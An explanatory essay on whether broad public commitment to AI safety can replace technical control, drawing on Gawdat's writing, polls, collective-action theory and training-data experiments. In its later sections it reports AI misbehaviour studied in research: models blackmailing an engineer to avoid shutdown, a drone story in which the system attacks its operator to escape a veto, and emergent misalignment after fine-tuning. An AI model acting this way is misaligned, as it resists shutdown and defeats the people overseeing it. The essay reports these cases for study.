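# Can broad public commitment to AI safety values substitute for technical control?

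## The claim and what it would mean for commitment to replace control

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm through misuse, error or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Much of its work goes into technical control, meaning methods such as training, testing, monitoring and containment that make an AI system behave as intended or keep it within set limits. Some writers doubt that these methods can control a machine more intelligent than its makers. They argue that advanced AI can turn out well without technical control if most of humanity has good values and acts on them. They rely on public commitment, which is a widely shared wish for AI to be developed safely, together with readiness to act on that wish as a voter, customer, worker or citizen.

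### Gawdat's claim

The boldest statement of this view is *Scary Smart* (2021) by Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for speculative projects. In the synopsis on the website of the publisher, Pan Macmillan, Gawdat tells the reader that the book isn't for engineers or policy makers, because "you are the only one that can fix it".

Gawdat gives several reasons for not relying on engineers to control AI. He told the interview site Thought Economics that the smartest hacker in the room always finds a way through the defences, and that AI will be the smartest. Researchers have described ways to contain a system, such as isolating it from the outside world ("boxing"), testing it in a simulation first, or fitting tripwires that detect dangerous behaviour. Gawdat said that no developer uses any of them, and that capitalism would drive companies away from control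 even if it were possible. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book adds that programmers of older software wrote out every rule, whereas a modern AI system learns from large numbers of examples, so its developers cannot dictate how it will make decisions and often cannot trace how it made them.

The hacker argument assumes that the machine will try to escape. Much technical work aims instead at alignment, which means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people at large, intend. An aligned system would have no reason to attack the defences. Gawdat also wants alignment, but unlike the engineers, he thinks ordinary people can bring it about by setting an example.

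He told the NZ Herald that the idea came to him as he watched machines do within weeks what takes children two years. It struck him that the machines were very fast children who were observing us. On this view, an AI system learns its values from what people do rather than from what they tell it. According to Shortform, it learns from what people write, tweet and "like", and from how they behave in the world. A system that finds narcissism, consumerism and conflict there will learn to value them.

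In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract from the book, Gawdat turns this into advice. He dismisses votes and petitions as bureaucracies that only ever produce a count. Instead, he advises people to object, in conversation and on social media, to the use of AI for selling, spying, gambling and killing. He also wants them to skip advertisements, search for what they need instead of clicking on what a feed recommends, and refuse to buy a new phone until it offers a real benefit. They should use and praise the kinds of AI they approve of, such as translation tools and self-driving cars. Gawdat concedes that his own efforts make no difference because only a minority behaves as he does, but he writes, "If all of us did this, the machine would change."

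That sentence is a conditional, and it leaves open how "all of us" would come to do it. The book also relies on a further belief, that a superior intelligence will find its own way to an answer that favours abundance and life, so people only need to speed it along or stop getting in its way. If this belief is true, human conduct modestly helps a process that would end well anyway, but if it is false, a good outcome depends entirely on imitation. Gawdat supports the belief in the Thought Economics interview with an analogy to nature, which makes more deer and more tigers rather than sparing one at the other's expense. But nature also produces parasites and extinctions, so the analogy is weak support for such a large claim.

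The content of the values is also a problem, because Gawdat admits that humans have never agreed on an ethical code. He relies instead on his belief that everyone wants to be happy, has compassion for those they care about, and wants to love and be loved. But a machine that had learned all of this would still have no basis for choosing in his own example, where a self-driving car must hit either a girl or an old woman.

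### Two routes from public values to a good outcome

Gawdat's advice conflates teaching a machine with pressuring a company. He skips an advertisement so that the system will stop showing it, and he urges readers not to buy the next iPhone until Apple makes something they need.

Public commitment could influence AI systems by two routes. In the training route, the systems absorb public values through what they learn from people. In the political route, people constrain those who build the systems, whether through votes, boycotts or strikes. The training route requires no law and no agreement between rival companies, but it works only if the public's good conduct still shapes the finished system after developers have processed the data, which experiments on training data can test. The political route does not depend on how machines learn, but it requires power over the builders.

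The AI researcher De Kai follows the training route. His *An Excerpt from Raising AI* describes the recommendation systems of YouTube, Reddit and Instagram as attention-seeking children who watch their users and learn to imitate them. In a talk at Georgetown University, he said, "We are the training data", and argued that guardrails and regulations alone would not save us. This is a weaker claim than Gawdat's because "alone" leaves some role for rules.

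*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a reply to De Kai on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts the comparison with children but disputes who the parents are. It treats the engineers who train a system as its early parents, since they shape its foundational values, and the companies that deploy it as its later parents. Users are the child's community, with influence but not a parent's responsibility. Regulation resembles child protective services, which step in when parents fail and are often underfunded and inconsistent. This seems the better use of the metaphor, because a user contributes a tiny share of the data and has no say over which data a developer keeps or which answers it rewards.

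A newer version of the idea includes control again. Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also doubts containment in *Raising AI* (Shah, 2026), a different book with the same main title as De Kai's. He illustrates the doubt with a story about a military drone, which he grants may have been only a thought experiment. The drone's human operator could veto its strikes, so the drone attacked the operator. When the team penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using. Shah concludes that a system which optimises hard enough will find a way around any added constraint.

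Shah proposes granting autonomy in stages. Strict rules apply while a system's abilities are narrow, explanation and negotiation follow as they broaden, and partnership comes once the system has surpassed people in some domains. He calls this the most demanding oversight regime humans have ever run. It requires technical control, because somebody has to impose the early rules, measure the system's abilities and decide when to loosen the rules. Shah's proposal therefore relaxes control over time without replacing it, and it supports Gawdat less than their shared language of parenting suggests.

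### What replacing control would require

A substitute can replace something that is missing. A partial substitute replaces some of what it did, as candles do in a power cut. A complement is worth more when the other thing is also present, as a smoke alarm is in a building with a fire escape. Public commitment could be any of these to technical control, and a simple formula helps to distinguish them. The formula is not taken from any of the works cited, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

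risk = b × h

Here b is the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI system within some period, and h is the chance of disaster if somebody does. The builders who matter most are the frontier developers, the few organisations able to train the most capable AI models. If b is 0.9 and h is 0.2, the risk is 0.18, and halving either b or h lowers it to 0.09.

Public commitment can lower b through restraint, which means not building or not releasing a system that one could build or release. It can also lower h, by making developers use existing safety methods that they would otherwise skip to save time or money, but it can't lower h further than the best known method allows. Suppose that method brings h down to 0.1. Once every developer uses it, the risk is 0.09, and more commitment won't reduce h because nobody knows how to. Reaching a risk of 0.01 with the same method would take a b of about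 0.1, meaning a 90% chance that nobody builds the system. On the political route, commitment replaces control fully only if b reaches zero, which would require everyone able to build the system to abstain for as long as the technology remained within reach.

Short of that, the value of commitment depends on which quantity it affects. A new method that lowers h from 0.2 to 0.02 would cut the risk from 0.18 to 0.018 if every developer adopted it, but would leave the risk unchanged if none did. A safety method and the will to use it are therefore complements. Restraint is closer to a partial substitute for technical control. Halving b removes 0.09 of risk when h is 0.2 but only 0.009 when h is 0.02, so restraint matters most where technical control is poor.

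The formula treats b and h as separate, which overstates the benefit of restraint in one respect. If careful developers hold back while careless ones carry on, b might fall to 0.6 while h rises to 0.3, leaving the risk at 0.18 as before. But delay also gives researchers time to find better methods and so lower the floor.

Gawdat writes that AI is coming and that nobody can prevent it, which puts b at or near 1. His hope is entirely in reducing h, which he expects a good upbringing to do without the engineers' help. If the training route worked as he describes, the floor would not apply, and commitment could replace control even with b at 1. This is a second way the claim could come true, and its plausibility depends on the evidence about how AI systems acquire values.

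### The political route as a chain of premises

The political route can be set out as five premises.

1. Most people hold the relevant values: they want safe AI and would accept some cost or delay to get it.
2. They act on those values when they vote, buy, work or protest.
3. Their action binds governments and companies, in the sense that it changes what these do and not only what they profess.
4. The binding covers everyone able to build the technology, including companies in other countries and groups outside the law.
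5. Restraint or good intention then suffices, without technical means.

Polls provide evidence about the first two premises. All five must hold for commitment to fully replace control. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The chances are surely not independent, since a public that cares enough to act is also more likely to influence its government. Each premise can also be partly true, in which case commitment would be a partial substitute.

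The last premise can mean two different things. If every developer refrains from building the system, the premise is true almost by definition, because a system that nobody builds cannot cause a disaster. If well-meaning developers build the system anyway, the premise means that good intentions alone make h small, which is far harder to defend.

Gawdat himself raises some of the strongest objections to this chain. In the Thought Economics interview, he described AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. If China builds, the United States must build, and the same holds between Facebook and Google. He thinks a treaty against development is impossible because a drug cartel could kidnap a few scientists and continue the work everyone else had abandoned. A cartel is an implausible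 frontier developer, given what it takes to train the largest models, but the objection to the fourth premise would still hold if just one capable government or company refused.

It also limits what Gawdat's boycotts could achieve. Customers who reject intrusive advertising may change how companies use AI. But they do little to slow the race for more capable systems as long as each company fears falling behind, so b hardly changes.

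In an August 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he applied the same reasoning to company leaders. He called Sundar Pichai, who heads Google's parent company Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, ethical people who were trying hard to make AI safe. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that no developer applies any control. But he held that they "have no choice", since a listed company owes its shareholders continued progress and no company can slow down without falling behind its competitors. He overstates the legal duty, because company law usually gives directors wide discretion over strategy. Competitive pressure, however, is a serious objection to any argument that relies on developers' good character.

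In the same interview, Gawdat said he had changed his mind about *Scary Smart*. He used to think people could still alter the course of events, but he now expected an unavoidable dystopia of 12 to 15 years, beginning in 2027. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* also reported this reversal. He still said a better course was entirely in human hands, but he doubted the second premise, because he was not confident that humanity had the awareness to take that course.

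His later remarks address the third. According to Infobae's *Un ex directivo de Google advirtió sobre la concentración de poder* (2026), he said that citizens no longer have a say in decisions and that corporate interests prevail. Although he had earlier dismissed votes and petitions, he also said that political will and well-directed state support could soften the coming loss of jobs. He has grown more hopeful about the machines themselves. In the 2025 interview he predicted that handing over fully to AI would be humanity's salvation, and that the danger until then lay in humans remaining in charge.

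## What people want from AI and whether they act on it

The first premise of the political route is that most people want safe AI. American pollsters asked about the pace of AI development several times in 2026, and the answers hardly changed between February and September.

### A steady majority for slowing down

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and wider for each party, so the true Republican share may not be a majority.

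The parties agreed more closely about controlling AI than about the pace of its development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half gave the same weight to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China.

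A week earlier, YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted development to slow down, but also thought the United States had to develop AI to stay competitive, and to do so faster than China.

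This majority predates the events of 2026. In 2023 a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found 72% in favour of slowing AI development and 8% in favour of speeding it up, Vox reported. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in September 2026 as in February, even though the leaders of some frontier developers were by then calling for a slowdown. Perhaps the people inclined to worry about the pace of AI had already made up their minds.

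### An experiment in seven countries

In an ordinary poll, people can favour safety without giving anything up for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead made people choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

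The proposals varied at random in three features: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair. The random variation let Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a proposal. Researchers call this design a conjoint experiment.

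Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly 56% to 44%. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 12 points somewhat understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, so respondents could not choose between aims. A rough calculation that excludes those pairs gives safety about 60% of the choices. That is a clear majority, but smaller than the 8 in 10 who want human control when the question involves no trade-off.

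Careless answers could have pulled the result towards 50–50. To detect them, people were asked to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news sources, and about 39% did not. But those who passed showed only slightly stronger preferences than the full sample.

| Country | Support for regulating AI (scale of 1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Who should develop the rules | Level of the rules |
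|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically clear | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
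| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

The Chinese result is the hardest to interpret. Chinese respondents gave the strongest support to regulation in general, but they also rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits in answering surveys. When they had to choose, they leaned towards safety, but a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if they had no preference. The preference is statistically significant only without the weights that correct for the make-up of the sample. The sample came from an online panel in which 46% were highly educated, and people living under an autocracy may be guarded when asked about government. The evidence is therefore consistent with a mild Chinese preference for safety but does not suggest a strong one.

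In both China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, respondents did not favour international rules. Highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs still ranked safety above innovation, but by a smaller margin than others did. If such people have more say over policy than the average citizen, a policy that follows their views will give safety less weight than the public would.

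The experiment covers only part of the first premise. Its questions covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not the frontier models that some people fear could escape control. The choice between safety and innovation was also abstract. Nobody had to accept a higher price or a later medical treatment, so the result shows which aim people rank higher but not how much they would give up for it.

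### What the percentages can hide

Some poll questions are worded in ways that favor the cautious answer. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if that slowed progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The alternative was to rush development and risk mistakes, which has little appeal. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a fairer question, because the fast option also offered a benefit. In that December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Still, the word "careful" makes the first option more appealing. Support for caution is lower when people are asked plainly about pace. It was also lower in the seven-country experiment, which described AI's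 benefits and risks at similar length before people chose. About six in ten therefore seems a safer estimate than eight in ten.

Some respondents have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% of respondents chose "not sure" when offered it in February 2026, while 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly. AP-NORC's September poll found a nearly identical share saying "too fast", but more people saying "about right" (27%) and "too slow" (8%). The two polls differ in date and sample, but the comparison suggests that people without a view tend to accept the current pace if pressed. The majority for "too fast" doesn't seem to depend on these respondents.

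Even so, many of those in the majority may not hold the view strongly. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of voters said AI had not made much difference in their lives (*Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%, perhaps because the issue is new and the parties have no settled positions on it.

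Party loyalty could change those views once the parties' positions are clear. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran with *The Economist* around 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September, after Trump had argued against slowing down. Two polls by different organisations can't establish a trend, but the gap would probably widen if Republicans were following Trump's lead.

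How much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act (its salience) is separate from which side they take. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in the congressional elections, and 44% said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh out of 16 issues. AI mattered more to voters who backed Democrats (54%) than to those who backed Republicans (34%). The National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that in an AP-NORC poll before the same elections, about 8 in 10 voters wanted Congress to give high priority to the cost of living, and about 4 in 10 to new laws on AI. These figures may overstate how much AI affects votes, because respondents could call any number of issues important, but voters must choose between candidates who differ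 on all of them at once.

Data centres are an exception. In the same Pew survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked such leaders. A data centre has a fixed location, so neighbours can object to it at a council meeting. But their objections may have nothing to do with safety, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

People also want things that conflict. The Americans in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down and wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China also slows down or if the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters largely agreed on caution but split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician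 who proposes a particular regulator may therefore lose much of the majority that supports regulation in general.

Finally, people can agree on "safety" and mean different things by it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC ran with the Washington Post and Ipsos in October. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to it hacking secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, which is a large share for such an outcome but about half the share who saw a high risk to jobs.

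"Control" can also mean many different things. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) begins with racing drivers who complain that AI now helps to decide how their engines deploy power. Their complaint is about a user's say over a tool. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey by the university's researchers in which fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. A law requiring a human to approve each of those decisions would satisfy many people who want human control. But it would not make a dangerous frontier model any safer, or make anyone less likely to build one.

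### Why people who agree may not act

The second premise is that people act on what they want. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they often don't. Safer AI is a public good, so people benefit from it whether or not they helped bring it about. Each person therefore does best if others do the work. If enough people reason this way, the work doesn't get done, even though everyone would be better off if they all shared it.

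Suppose an AI safety law would be worth $5,000 to each of 250 million adults, and a day of campaigning for it costs each participant $50 in fares and lost wages. The law passes if enough people take part. Turnout is equally likely to be any of a million numbers around the one required, so the chance that one extra person makes the difference is one in a million.

expected personal gain = chance of being decisive × benefit = 1/1,000,000 × $5,000 = $0.005

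A person who counts only her own gain would be spending $50 on the day for an expected return of half a cent. To break even, she would need a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the outcome. Yet if ten million people took part and the law passed, they would have spent a total of $500 million on something worth $1.25 trillion to the country.

The calculation changes if she has the good values that Gawdat's argument relies on. If she cares about other people's gains as much as her own, she multiplies the half cent by 250 million, and her expected contribution rises to $1.25 million. Even if she gives strangers only a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, the figure is about $1,250, still far more than $50. Olson's problem is therefore less serious for a public with good values than for a selfish one. But this reply depends on her believing she has some chance of being decisive, because if she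 thinks the chance is zero, the expected gain is zero however much she cares about others.

Many Americans seem to hold something close to that belief. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the Fox News poll of January 2026, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% thought the Democrats would do the better job and 21% the Republicans. People who trust neither party have no obvious way to vote for stricter rules if they want them.

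Olson also argued that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. There are only a few frontier developers, and each has so much at stake that it will lobby even if no other developer does. Large groups can still organise by offering members something that outsiders don't get, as trade unions do with legal help or insurance. A movement for AI safety has less to offer, mainly companionship and the satisfaction of taking part.

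People may also stay quiet because they misjudge one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The students thought others were more comfortable than they were. They could see one another drink, but they kept their doubts about it private.

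The same conditions exist for AI, because people can see colleagues using a chatbot but can't see their misgivings. Whether Americans misjudge one another's views on AI is an open question. A survey would have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think, and the published results of the AP-NORC and CBS polls cover only the first. Newspapers have reported since 2023 that a majority favours slowing AI down, which should limit the error among people who follow the news. But a worldwide survey has found this kind of misjudgement about climate action, so it can persist even on a widely discussed subject. If the error exists, it would be easy to correct, since people would only need to learn the true figure.

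### Worried users

Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used it in everyday personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

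Some people who use AI also worry about it. If 72% of people have used an AI tool and 64% think AI is developing too fast, then at least 36% have used an AI tool and think AI is developing too fast. This figure is approximate because the two percentages come from different surveys.

People may keep using AI because their worry is shallow, or because they distinguish between their own interests and everyone's. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A person who gives up a chatbot loses its help and makes no noticeable difference to the company's revenue. This is Olson's problem again, so using AI doesn't prove that the worry is insincere. The share of people who never used AI at work also fell, from 58% to 45%, and some may have had little choice, because employers often decide which tools their staff use.

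Olson's problem also makes people less likely to follow Gawdat's advice, because those who find AI personally useful have little reason to change how they use it while few others do. An organised boycott is different because people who join have some assurance that others are doing the same.

### Whether a committed minority is enough

Two well-known findings suggest that change doesn't require a majority to act. If so, Olson's problem matters less, since a movement could succeed even if most of its sympathisers did nothing.

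The first comes from Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), who tested the effect of a determined minority in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They formed ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people. In each round, software paired up the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players proposed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but after repeated rounds with changing partners, everyone in a group used the same name.

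The researchers then added activists, who were instructed to use a different name every time, whatever their partners did. The old name survived when activists made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the other players switched to the new one when activists made up about a quarter or more. Each player wants to match the next partner, so once she has met enough people who use the new name, it becomes her best guess.

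This could happen with norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that people enforce through disapproval or punishment. For example, engineers might come to regard releasing a model without outside testing as unprofessional. If most of them already disapproved but kept quiet because they thought they were alone, a determined minority could change what they all expected of each other by speaking up. The experiment supports this possibility, although Centola and his colleagues say that the share of people needed will vary with the setting.

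The naming experiment offers much less support for the idea that a quarter of the public could stop companies from building dangerous AI. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they made money by agreeing. A frontier developer, however, may gain by doing what the others have given up, since it would then have the market to itself. The activists also never wavered, because the researchers had told them not to. More than a quarter of voters (44%) called AI very important to their vote, but a survey answer doesn't show that they would be as persistent.

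The second finding is the 3.5% rule. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The campaigns sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth later reported that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the campaign's peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

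In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth qualified the finding. The uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part, so the rule is a tendency, not a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Organisation, leadership and the ability to keep going may matter as much as numbers, and they often explain how a movement attracted so many people. Chenoweth also warned that the figure comes from past movements that weren't aiming for it. A movement that brings 3.5% of the population onto the streets for one day, without the wide support such a turnout used to indicate, may achieve much less.

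Applying the rule to AI takes it even further from the cases it was based on. A government falls when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying it, and a large protest can persuade them to stop because it includes their friends and relatives. AI companies depend mainly on the cooperation of their staff, investors and customers, many of whom live in other countries. The campaigns in Chenoweth's data also mostly tried to remove a government, whereas a campaign for an AI law asks one to act. Still, the finding does show that a small share of a population can have a large effect if it is active and well organised. The campaign for safer AI has had a majority on its side since at least 2023, so by that standard it lacks active participants.

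## Whether people's values reach AI systems through training data

Whether people's values can reach AI systems through training data, as Gawdat hopes, depends on how developers make these systems, especially language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

### How a language model acquires its conduct

A developer first collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and trains a model to predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each prediction, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of its training text.

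Suppose that people's stories about lost wallets end with the finder returning the wallet 70% of the time and keeping it 30%. A base model that has learned these proportions will write endings in about the same ratio. This resembles Gawdat's picture in that every writer has some influence, and if the public wrote more stories about honest finders, the model would too. However, the influence comes from writing. Clicks and skipped advertisements can train a recommendation system, but they add no text to the web for a language model to learn from.

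The developer also decides which text to use. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 6.9 billion parameters that was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. In this second stage, called midtraining, the developer's selection matters more than how much people have written.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million of them, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, or less than 1% of the tokens the model had already been trained on. They then trained the model on 270,000 pairs of answers, making the answer marked as better in each pair more likely. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers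 and human raters, a program or another model score them. At this stage, the people who influence the model are those who write the examples and scoring rules, a small group that the developer employs or hires.

Ratings can easily outweigh what most writers did. In a standard idealisation of this kind of training, the odds of one answer over another change as follows:

odds after = odds before × e^(r/β)

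r is how much higher the first answer is rated than the second, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. The odds of keeping the wallet start at 3 to 7. If a developer's ratings favour keeping it and r/β is 3, the odds rise about twentyfold, and finders in the model's stories keep the wallet roughly 90% of the time, compared with 30% in the human stories.

In the formula, ratings multiply the odds a behaviour already has in the base model, so they have little effect on behaviour that almost never appears there. The public's writing supplies a range of possible conduct, and the developer selects from it.

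### What happens when the stories about AI change

Tice and colleagues tested whether the way people write about AI affects how a model behaves. They compared four versions of their model, each trained on different text about AI. One was trained on unaltered web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in a bad light, about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the unaltered text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

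The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that was tempting, for example because it would help the system gain resources or avoid being shut down. The extra documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the results before post-training.

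| What the model had read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the training route, because they show that what real people had written about AI changed the model's choices for the worse. The text ranged from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety, so some of it came from people who were trying to prevent the behaviour they described. A writer's good intentions evidently don't guarantee a good influence on the model.

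The last row shows the largest effect, but the researchers had other language models write the documents responsible for it, so none came from the public. These documents made up about 1% of the text, and the rest was the same web text that had produced a misalignment rate of 45%. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak tendency either way, and adding the generated documents gave it a strong one.

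All four versions then went through identical post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The benefit of those documents therefore survived post-training, but the harm from documents about badly behaved AI did not, since the version trained on them now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

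These were small models by 2026 standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning. Employees of Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude, have since reported similar results with larger models and with reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an earlier Claude model had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think its safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction would. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

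Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on machine-written documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an interest in reporting success, but Kutasov and colleagues say that these methods can't replace good reinforcement learning.

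Whoever writes the documents about a model's specification has a great deal of power over the values it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values.

### How later training can override earlier text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the values a model absorbs from text can be very fragile. The developer's later choices therefore matter more than they would if those values were firmly fixed. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses a ship and crew for each trading run. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, even when a cheaper crew is available. The model then learned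 the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice.

In test cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut that rate to 13%. The effect was smaller in the other direction. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, and 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

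The task was artificial, and Baines and colleagues warn that frontier developers may use better methods than theirs. Their result is compatible with the more hopeful ones. Anthropic's later training aimed at harmlessness, and Tice and colleagues' post-training didn't reward the misaligned choices in their scenarios. The good influence lasted when later training supported it or didn't oppose it, but collapsed when a few training examples contradicted it. A developer whose commercial training rewards the wrong conduct, even by accident, could therefore undo what the model had learned from well-meaning text.

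Later training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated the enslavement of humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad, but that answers to some questions are much worse than answers to others.

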